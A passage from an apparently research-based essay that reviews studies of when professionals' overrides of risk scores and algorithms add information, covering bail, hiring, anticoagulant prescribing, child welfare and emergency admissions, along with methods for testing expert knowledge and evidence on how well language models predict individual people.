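The weaker judges also seem to have reacted more strongly to shocking news than the better judges. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, a rape or another very serious crime while awaiting trial for something else. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and such a case is almost no guide to the next, unrelated defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that the weaker judges' rate was down by about 12 points at its lowest, two shifts after the case. Across all the judges, the release rate for nonwhite defendants fell by 10 points, with no clear change for white defendants. The extra detentions did not noticeably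 reduce misconduct among those released. The difference between the better and weaker judges is borderline statistically significant, but the overall fall in releases is clear.

Defendants took almost no part in these decisions. Judges rarely asked them questions, and public defenders added little. The study therefore tests what officials know about strangers, and it doesn't show how useful a defendant's own objection to the algorithm's forecast would have been.

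### Managers who hire against a test

Employers face the same missing-outcome problem, because nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. An online test, fitted to the records of earlier workers, rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

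A manager made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time. Length of stay matters in these jobs because the firms paid for several weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

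Hoffman and colleagues partly made up for the missing outcomes by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but hired later. Compared with red applicants hired as exceptions, the passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer and the passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. Passed-over greens stayed 4 percent longer than yellows hired as exceptions, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

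Managers might have been looking for fast workers rather than loyal ones. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no sign that exceptions were more productive. The lack of data on job offers is a harder problem. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager never chose to make one. The researchers reduced this problem by averaging over many rounds of hiring and comparing managers at the same location, but they couldn't remove it. Their result also concerns managers who make many exceptions, so it doesn't show that a manager who makes only a few, for strong reasons, would do better by making none.

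### Doctors who depart from a guideline

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of a stroke. Blood thinners such as warfarin lower that risk but can cause dangerous bleeding. Under clinical guidelines, doctors are supposed to use a tally called CHADS2 to decide whether to prescribe them. The tally, which is about as simple as Burgess's parole score, gives a patient one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

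Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied about 113,000 patients of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of CHADS2 to find out when the doctor knew about it. Even after first mentioning it, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases.

The missing outcome here is what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. The researchers estimated it by using machine learning on data from eight randomized trials to work out how much the drug reduced strokes for different kinds of patients. They then applied the estimates to the veterans. The doctors treated 49.8 percent of the patients and prevented 49.4 percent of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, about what they would have achieved by choosing patients at random.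 Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 14 percent more strokes. Prescribing by a score that used everything the trials showed about stroke reduction would have prevented 22 percent more.

Doctors often say they withhold the drug from frail patients who might fall and bleed. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues added past fractures, dizziness, liver disease and many other details from the medical records, but these explained little of the doctors' decisions. When the researchers moved prescriptions only between patients with a similar risk of dying, the best score still prevented 19 percent more strokes.

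These checks can find a reason only if somebody recorded it. If the doctors knew something about a patient's likely response that isn't in the records or the trials, the simulation makes their choices look worse than they were. Someone who fears bleeding more than a stroke may also refuse warfarin without making any forecasting error, but in prescription data this looks the same as a doctor's mistake.

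### Catching a score that is wrong

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from a computer fault in a child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave the tool to its hotline staff. It scored each report of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, based on the family's records, and the staff then decided whether to send an investigator. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in foster care was high enough, the tool labeled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

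The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often returning a zero when there was a history to report. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff investigated 66 percent of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The home visits supported these choices, as the agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

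The staff could do this because they heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had misread. These overrides corrected a faulty input, and the study compared the staff's decisions mainly with the score that the tool would have given if it had worked. The results therefore show that people can protect a decision from a broken algorithm, but not that they would improve on a working one. Even with access to the records, the staff investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had wrongly labeled mandatory.

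### Overrides that serve a different aim

Child protection also provides the strongest recent evidence that professionals can use an algorithm well without always following it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial with 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years.

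Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent. Hospitals record these admissions whether or not a team investigates the family. The teams investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the children with high scores, but they chose different families. Their notes suggest that they paid more attention to how a family's situation had changed.

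One likely explanation is that the score estimated how much danger a child was in, while the teams also had to consider how much good a visit would do. For example, a family with a long history may score 18 every time somebody calls, even though the agency already visits every week, while a family that scores 9 may have a violent new partner in the house. Sending the investigator to the second family goes against the ranking but may protect more children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have done. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself.

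Professionals who override an algorithm may be pursuing a different aim, but that aim can be a bad one. Virginia judges have had a risk score for felony sentencing since 2003. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges departed from its advice in favor of defendants who were young, married or employed. Youth raises the risk of another crime, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy, so leniency toward young defendants may not be a forecasting error. The judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied, which looks more like prejudice than a legitimate aim. We could not decide which of these departures to allow from outcome data alone, because that depends on the purpose of sentencing.

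### Telling the kinds of override apart

Two other field studies show that a decision against a score may reveal little. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university on 19,545 applications. They built two equally accurate models that put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. Applicants were hardly more likely to get in when the officers saw the more favorable score. The officers may have had good reasons for their decisions, or they may have paid little attention to the score. Since no outcome defines the right class of students, the experiment can't show whether they chose well.

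Schechtman, Brandon and Stafford (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined a trial at Georgia State University in which an algorithm warned advisors about students who might be in trouble. They estimate that in two out of three interventions, advisors plausibly relied on facts the algorithm lacked. This is evidence that advisors used private information, but it doesn't show that the information led them to the right students.

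| Study | Faulty input | Missing fact | Different aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues, bail | Can't separate it from a missing fact | Yes, as an average over a judge's cases | Partly, by redefining misconduct |
| Hoffman and colleagues, hiring | Can't separate it from a missing fact | Yes, as an average over a manager's hires | Partly, through output per hour |
| Abaluck and colleagues, stroke | No | Only if the trials or medical records contain it | Partly, for concern about frailty |
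| De-Arteaga and colleagues, child welfare | Yes | No | No |
| Grimon and Mills, child welfare | No | Suggested by team notes | Suggested by who gained from visits |
| Schechtman and colleagues, advising | No | Use of the fact, but not its value | No |
| Lee and colleagues, admissions | No | No | No |

None of these methods can establish that a particular override was correct. A judge with a poor average may have been right about one defendant for an excellent reason, but the average would not show it.

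Professionals sometimes override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to the person being judged. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that develops medical AI, lists reasons such as a lack of time, a clinic's own rules and a clinician's inexperience with a treatment. The paper has no outcome data yet, but it describes a problem for any AI that learns from its users' disagreements. If 35 of 50 doctors rejected a recommended heart drug because they had never started a patient on it, an AI that treated every rejection as evidence against the drug would stop recommending a treatment that works.

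## How to test whether a person knows something the model does not

Comparing average accuracy can't show whether a person has private information, because someone can know something a model doesn't and still predict less accurately, like the overconfident parole officer described earlier. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two unrelated quantities, X and U, plus some luck. The model has only X but uses it perfectly. The expert has both but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is inconsistent from one case to the next. The model can easily be more accurate than the expert, yet the expert's forecasts contain information about U that no model could work out from X.

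The test uses pairs of cases whose recorded facts are the same or nearly the same. Suppose two patients have identical files, and a physician admits one to the hospital and sends the other home. If the physician knew nothing useful beyond the files, chance determined which patient was admitted, and swapping the decisions would not increase errors on average. The researchers take many such pairs, swap the decisions in about half of them at random, recount the errors, and repeat this many times. If the real decisions have fewer errors than 99 percent of the shuffled versions, the physician was probably using information outside the files.

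The same idea applies to people who disagree with a forecast about themselves. An objection is informative if it reflects private information and so makes the objector more likely to be right. To find out whether a kind of objection is informative, researchers would have to compare people whose recorded facts are alike and check whether those who object turn out differently from those who don't.

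### Grouping cases that look the same to the model

In practice, few cases have identical files. The swapping test also gives one answer for all the cases, so it doesn't show when to listen to the person. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, deal with both problems by forming larger groups. They start with a class of models, F, containing every model someone could realistically use for the task, and then divide the cases into groups within which none of these models predicts much about the outcome.

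Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome, and f(X) the forecast that a model f makes from the facts. A group S is indistinguishable if, for every f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. This means that within the group, no model in the class gives forecasts that track the outcome more than trivially. The group may still have a high or low risk. For example, the models can place a patient in the high-risk group but can't predict which of its members will fall ill.

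The researchers then check whether the person's forecasts track the outcome within each group. If they do, a simple formula fitted to that group turns the person's forecast into a probability; otherwise, the formula gives the forecast no weight. Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group, this formula's squared error is lower than that of any model in F by at least four times the square of the covariance between the person's forecast and the outcome, minus 2α.

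Suppose half of the patients in a group will become seriously ill, and no model can predict which half. A physician admits 80 percent of those who will and 40 percent of those who won't. Forecasting a 50 percent chance for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25. Of the patients the physician admits, 67 percent become ill, compared with 25 percent of the others. Using those two figures as forecasts lowers the score to about 0.21. A physician who was reliably wrong would help just as much, because the formula could reverse the judgments.

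### Private information or better use of the same facts

A person may pass this test without having private information. If F contains only simple models, the person may be using the recorded facts in a way that those models can't. If F contained every possible way of using the recorded facts, a person would need some further fact to tell the members of a group apart.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found an example of people making better use of the same information. They compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists had no other facts about the patients, and overall they did about as well as the algorithms. All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays. Among these, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients who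 had no collapse, but missed between 7 and 27 percent of the real collapses. The study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so habits that radiologists share may explain part of this result.

The same paper reanalyzed an experiment in which people guessed from photographs which teams had succeeded at an escape-room puzzle. The best group of guessers was right 67.3 percent of the time. A model that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2 percent of the time. But the people's guesses helped predict success among teams the model rated about equally. The guessers saw the whole photograph, so they may have noticed things that weren't among the 33 features.

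A better model might eventually match the radiologists, since everything they used was in the image. Improving the escape-room model would not recover a detail that its 33 features leave out, so someone would have to add that detail to the input.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

The most detailed application of the method concerns how physicians decide whether to admit emergency room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by combining nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and liver disease, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

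Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 of these patients, who came to three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome. They treated each decision to admit a patient as a forecast of a bad outcome.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
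|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians made the fewest correct decisions, mainly because they were cautious. A cutoff of 7 produces the most correct decisions, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who need care.

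The researchers tested whether the physicians knew anything that the score leaves out by sorting 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, each matched on all nine facts. Within these groups, the physicians' decisions tended to predict who would have a bad outcome. The physicians may have used facts such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025). But most groups contained only a handful of patients, and about 33 of the 669 would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance, so this analysis can't show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion.

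Grouping patients by their total score gives much larger groups. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, but another formula using the same nine facts might have done so too. Alur and colleagues therefore compromised by letting F be the class of small decision trees, which sort patients using at most three yes-or-no questions about the nine facts and the score. This gave seven groups. Among the 724 patients set aside for testing, physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within the groups, most clearly in one of them.

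Adding the physicians' decisions lowered the average squared error only slightly, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and with so few test patients the difference could easily be chance. The decision to admit may also have affected the outcome, since only an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure in the hospital. The researchers reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and that patients wrongly sent home would often return and be counted as bad outcomes, but these points only reduce the problem.

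A hospital could also use the seven groups to divide decisions between physicians and a fixed rule. For each group, it could admit everyone, send everyone home, or leave the decision to the physician, which makes 2,187 possible combinations. One combination admits every patient whose predicted risk is at least 90 percent and leaves the other patients to the physicians. The results are exactly the same as the physicians' own, because they admitted everyone in that group anyway, but the physicians make 7.6 percent fewer decisions.

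A more heavily automated rule leaves physicians only the group where their judgment added the most, and automates the other 86 percent of decisions. It admits 97.4 percent of the patients who have a bad outcome and 53.6 percent of the others, while the physicians admit 99.7 percent and 77 percent. For every 1,000 patients, that means about 10 more missed cases and 136 fewer needless admissions. Guidelines call for catching at least 99 percent of bad outcomes, so Alur and colleagues warn against using this rule on real patients. Much of the reduction in needless admissions also seems to come from the score and not from the physicians' knowledge, because admitting everyone with a score above 2 catches 97 percent of the bad outcomes and admits 57 percent of the other patients.

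### When to hand a case to a person

Computer scientists call the problem of dividing cases between a model and a person "learning to defer". For a case with recorded facts x, the model should hand the case over when

L_model(x) > L_person(x) + c,

where L is the expected loss from each one's decision and c is the cost of asking the person. If all mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss is just the chance of a mistake. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves this rule for a cheap model that can pass cases to an expensive one, and the reasoning is the same for a person.

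The model's own uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should defer to a person, because the person's chance of being wrong also matters. Suppose that asking the person is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 5 percentage points. If the model has a 40 percent chance of being wrong and the person has a 45 percent chance, the model should keep the case, although it is very unsure. But it should defer on a case where it is fairly confident, with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, if the person's chance is only 2 percent.

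In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), models that accounted for the person's strengths and weaknesses were more accurate than models that handed over cases based only on their own uncertainty, regardless of the share handed over. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) reports gains in diagnosing diabetic eye disease from a similar approach that used estimates of both the algorithm's and the doctors' errors on each case.

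A model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be poor. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

In some settings, however, the AI's confidence can work well for deciding when to rely on a person instead. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked online participants to judge whether statements were true, and measured how often they were right at each level of AI confidence. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left the rest to people. This did about as well as an ideal combination of the AI's forecasts and the people's own probabilities. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, the best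 division of labor would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But these participants had no special knowledge of the statements, while people asking about their own lives usually know a lot that the AI doesn't.

The deferral rule also assumes that everyone wants the same result. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers someone who has private information but different aims, such as a social worker who avoids investigations because they take effort. Letting the worker decide benefits the agency only if the worker's information could change the decision and the agency would make the same decision as the worker if it had that information.

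Handing the whole decision to a person can waste the model's information. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four equally likely outcomes, each corresponding to a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model has one fact and the person has the other, so each is right half the time. Choosing which of them decides can't raise accuracy above 50 percent if the choice depends only on the model's fact. If the person instead gives the missing fact to the model, the model is always right. Under the researchers' "learning to ask" rule, the model requests extra information when it would reduce the model's expected loss by more than a threshold, which depends on how often the model is allowed to consult people.

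### Advice that repeats what a person already knows

Information can also go from the AI to the person making the decision. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show that accurate advice can make this person's decisions worse when they treat it as a fresh opinion although it rests on evidence they already have. For example, suppose a doctor reads a worrying blood test, and an AI then gives a warning based mostly on the same test. If the doctor treats the warning as independent confirmation, they count the test twice.

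In their model, the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Three further numbers describe the precision of the available information, where higher precision means less error: τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence, and τ_A for the AI's. Let T be the sum of the three. Someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

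The first term is the error the person would have if all the AI's evidence were new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table applies the formula with τ₀ and τ_H equal to 1 and τ_A equal to 0.5. Without advice, the person's expected error is 0.50.

| Overlap | Error with advice, ignoring the overlap | Error with advice, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
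| 80% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

When people ignore the overlap (λ), the AI's advice always helps them if λ is below one half. Above that, it helps only if the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so weak advice does harm. People who correctly allow for the overlap are never worse off for using the advice. Amin and colleagues also find that if people keep ignoring the overlap while AI improves, the AI eventually does better alone than with them.

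This result is mathematical, and real people also make other mistakes. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave about the right weight to the AI's forecast but too much to their own impressions. A designer who corrected only for double counting would have missed their main error.

An AI that learns from objections could count evidence twice in the same way. Suppose a user says they are miserable at work, and the assistant takes this into account but still advises them to stay. If the user then objects mainly because of that misery, and the assistant treats the objection as new evidence, it will give the misery too much weight. Comparing only cases that look the same to the model helps to avoid this, because the model has already taken the recorded facts into account in each case.

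### Testing a single user

These methods need many similar cases, a record of who disagreed, and an outcome that everyone accepts. The emergency-room study had all three, but they are usually missing when a user wants to leave a steady job and retrain as a nurse. The decision may come up once in a lifetime, the assistant may have no record of earlier disagreements, and people can reasonably differ about whether the change was a success.

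The user's own record could partly fill the gap. An assistant with a long memory could note each time the user went against its advice and later ask how things turned out. But such a record grows slowly, and a short one is weak evidence. If a user had overridden the assistant ten times and been right seven times, someone tossing a coin would still do at least as well 17 percent of the time. The ten decisions would also probably concern different things, and someone who knows which films they will like may still be a poor judge of careers. The better bail judges stayed better from one set of cases to the next, but those cases were all of the same kind.

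A company could look at other users to whom its assistant gave a 30 percent chance of being glad they had changed careers, and who objected and changed anyway. If 45 percent of them were glad, their objections might have been informative, or the assistant's forecasts might have been too low for everyone, including those who took its advice. To tell which, the company would have to know how the people who stayed would have felt if they had changed careers, which nobody observes.

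Using people's reasons would make the comparison more precise. The method of Alur and colleagues can use free text instead of a numerical forecast, so the company could check whether users who say their employer is about to close are right more often than users who say they are bored. This is close to what Meehl recommended for clinicians who claim that a case is special. However, Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may exaggerate when a system acts on what they report. If users learn that a certain reason changes the assistant's advice, some will give it even when it is false, and it will become less informative.

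Later regret could serve as the outcome, since it reflects the user's own standards and not the company's, but it is a doubtful measure. People may make peace with whatever they chose, and someone who regrets the first year of nursing school may be glad five years later. A person who badly wants to be a nurse will also probably study harder, so the wish can help bring about its own success. The wish would then predict the outcome even if the user knew nothing relevant that the assistant didn't. Alur and colleagues say their method doesn't cover cases where the forecast itself changes the outcome, and career advice can easily do that by discouraging people.

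Actions are harder to test than forecasts. Schechtman and colleagues adapted a test by Alur and colleagues to college advisors, who kept logs of 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 possible interventions. They prove that such records alone can't establish that an advisor chose the right action for the right student. For example, an advisor may send the most motivated students to career counseling. Those students will later do well even if the counseling is useless, so the advisor's choices will seem wise. A user's decision to change careers raises the same difficulty, and there is only one person to study.

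The assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking why the user disagrees, because it can use a stated fact without knowing how good the user's judgment usually is. If the user can't give a reason, the assistant has to rely on how similar objections turned out for other people. If that evidence showed that such objections raise the chance of a good result from 30 to 45 percent, the best forecast for this user would be 45 percent.

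## How well AI systems predict individual people

Knowing how good the AI's forecast was helps in deciding how much an objection to it should count. People who ask an AI about their own lives usually use a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and answers in ordinary sentences.

A language model is neither clearly clinical nor clearly actuarial in Meehl's sense. Like a clinician, it can consider details that nobody has turned into a number, such as a remark about a sick parent. Usually nobody has fitted it to outcomes for the task. When a chatbot estimates whether someone would be happy as a nurse, it relies on what it picked up from text, much as a clinician relies on general experience, rather than on weights calculated from the records of people who retrained as nurses.

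In some ways a language model is closer to a formula than to a human expert. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and it gives much the same answer when someone repeats a question. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, had GPT-5.6 Sol estimate each cancer patient's survival time three times, and the standard deviation of a patient's estimates averaged only 0.23 years. Much of a rule's advantage over experts comes from consistency, so language models might share that advantage, but a model that answers the same question consistently can still give very different answers when someone rewords it.

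### One interview, 880 ratings

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, used transcripts of interviews with 189 adults. Before the interview, each adult had filled in a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression, scored from 0 to 24. About 30 percent scored 10 or more, which counts as a positive screen. Lin then had 11 language models rate each participant from the transcript, varying the instructions, the answer format and the way the score was calculated, which produced 880 ratings of every person.

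In the main analysis, the choice of model accounted for 30.0 percent of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people accounted for only 10.5 percent. Half of the 880 versions flagged a participant whose score was 5. Some versions were poor, so Lin also looked at those that rated someone with a positive screen higher than someone without one at least 70 percent of the time. Two of these versions, picked at random, still gave opposite verdicts on 40 percent of people.

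Most of this disagreement arose because some models gave everyone higher scores than others did. For example, two of the models ranked people almost equally well but would flag very different numbers of them. Out of 100 people, of whom 30 would screen positive, the first model would flag 24, miss 14 of the 30, and classify 78 people correctly overall. The second would flag 80, miss one, and classify 48 correctly. Someone who flagged nobody would classify 70 correctly.

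Choices with no clinical meaning also changed the results. In one format, the models answered with letters from A to D. When Lin reversed the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

Lin partly fixed the problem by setting a new cutoff for each version, using the questionnaires of 40 participants. Average accuracy on the other participants rose from 61 to 75 percent, and disagreement fell from 40 to 20 percent. Both are large improvements, although 75 percent is only about five points better than flagging nobody. A clinic that did this and then kept the model, the wording and the cutoff fixed would in effect be using a statistical rule that includes a language model.

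The study tested only openly available models with up to 21 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first, so the strongest current models may be more consistent. Clinicians did not rate the transcripts, and they might also have disagreed a lot. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews.

### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

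In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave the models facts such as a person's income, health, marital status and country, and had them estimate how satisfied the person currently was with life, on a scale that runs up to 10. This is easier than predicting how satisfied someone would be after changing careers, which is mostly what a person who asks about such a change wants to know. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary regression to most of the survey data and tested it on the rest.

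The regression was off by 1.37 points on average, and the language models by 1.57 to 1.80 points. That gap of 0.20 to 0.43 points is sizable given that, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues note, a major event such as unemployment or marriage shifts people's satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

The models broadly identified which facts matter, as Dawes would have expected of an expert, but gave many of them the wrong weight. They overestimated the effects of unemployment and poor health, and most also overestimated the effect of education. They underestimated the effects of income and people's sense of freedom, as well as the differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, depending on the country, while the models put most countries within half a point of the American level.

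Dawes found that using the wrong weights lowers accuracy only slightly, but he measured accuracy by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Average error also increases when forecasts are too high or too low for a whole country, which may explain part of the regression's lead.

The language models' errors were largest for the least satisfied people, those who rated their lives at 4 or below. The regression showed the same pattern. Some of this error is unavoidable, because even the best single forecast for people with the same recorded facts will be far off for the least satisfied among them. But the pattern was stronger in the language models, so they seem to have made additional errors.

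Three of the four models came out in 2024 and the fourth in early 2025. Researchers have since tested newer models on a closely related task, predicting how a particular person will answer a question, and these still have trouble telling people apart.

### Predicting the typical answer

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for real people. They give the model a description of someone, often with that person's answers to earlier surveys, and ask it how the person would answer a new question. The models often score 70 percent or more, but they may do this by predicting how people usually answer, not by picking up on anything specific to the person.

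Suppose five people rate how much they would enjoy living alone, from 0 to 100. One forecaster predicts the average rating, 60, for everybody. Another bases each prediction on information about that person.

| Person | Actual rating | Average for everyone | Personal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Ben | 65 | 60 | 80 |
| Chloe | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Dev | 75 | 60 | 90 |
| Eva | 30 | 60 | 35 |
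| Average error | | 12 | 13 |

The forecaster who treats everybody alike has the smaller average error but is 30 points off for Eva. The personal forecasts are only 5 points off for her, though they are no better for any of the other four people. Choosing the forecaster with the smaller average error would mean losing the only sign that Eva is different. Taking the midpoint of the two forecasts for each person lowers the average error to 8.5, so the personal forecasts contain useful information even though they are less accurate on average.

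Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) made this comparison with real data in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, testing the language models from four earlier projects against a forecaster that always predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. They also measured how much of each person's difference from that average the models could explain. In the table, a score of 100 would mean that every prediction was exactly right. The projects scored accuracy differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

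| Data | Language model | Average answer | Personal differences explained by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new studies of survey participants | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey that repeated its questions | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US political survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average of other people's answers scored higher than the language models in every comparison. It had an advantage, because the models had no access to other people's answers to the test questions. A company with a new question couldn't use this method until it had collected answers to average. Still, the comparison shows that a score of about 75 is no evidence that a model knows anything about the individual.

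On the first set of studies in the table, four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained between 2.2 and 3.4 percent of the personal differences, less than the older GPT-4.1. More detailed descriptions of the person helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 percent with no description, 2.2 percent with demographic facts, and 4.4 percent with the full record of earlier surveys.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reached similar results with other recent models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Some of their data came from the same survey that Ahn and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent. The models were 68 to 72 percent accurate over 17 tasks. But on single questions, the correlation between the models' answers and the real people's answers was mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks it was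 no higher than chance could produce.

The models' answers also varied less than people's and were often more sensible. In one scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models, answering on behalf of real participants, refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time. A model that predicts the textbook choice will be wrong about many ordinary people too.

Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of the personal facts mattered more than their number. For predicting answers to a personality questionnaire, facts closely related to personality worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts alone worked much less well. An assistant with years of stored conversations may therefore have little information relevant to a new question.

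In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) show how an average can hide poor predictions for unusual people. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to new experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average. Two smaller models were off by 0.47 without reading any posts. These users had a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumes everyone is open-minded will have a low average error. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The sample is small and the models are old, so this is weak evidence about what current models can do. None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

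### What the person's own answer adds

People sometimes give different answers to the same question for no lasting reason. No forecaster could predict this noise, so missing it shouldn't count against a model. Ahn and colleagues could measure this noise because one of their surveys repeated its questions after about four weeks. About 39 percent of the variation in personal differences was noise, and the other 61 percent was stable.

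Only about 6 of those 61 percentage points came from general tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything. The other 55 came from people's views on particular questions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A general description of that person would probably leave out both preferences.

The language model recovered about 10 percent of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent. Asking people directly was therefore several times more informative than having a model infer their answer from their other answers, although an unconscious patient cannot be asked.

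The result is about predicting what people will say, not how their lives will go. A user who says in March that they want to be a nurse will probably say so again in April, but the survey doesn't show whether people who acted on such wishes were glad they did.

The same survey roughly separates what the model missed from what the data lacked. Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression to the records behind the personal descriptions, using other participants' answers to learn which facts mattered for each question. It explained 15 percent of the variation in personal differences, compared with the language model's 5 percent, so the records contained at least three times as much usable information as the model extracted. Another 46 percent was stable, but the regression didn't explain it either, because the records lacked the relevant facts or the regression couldn't use them.

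### Where AI predicts well

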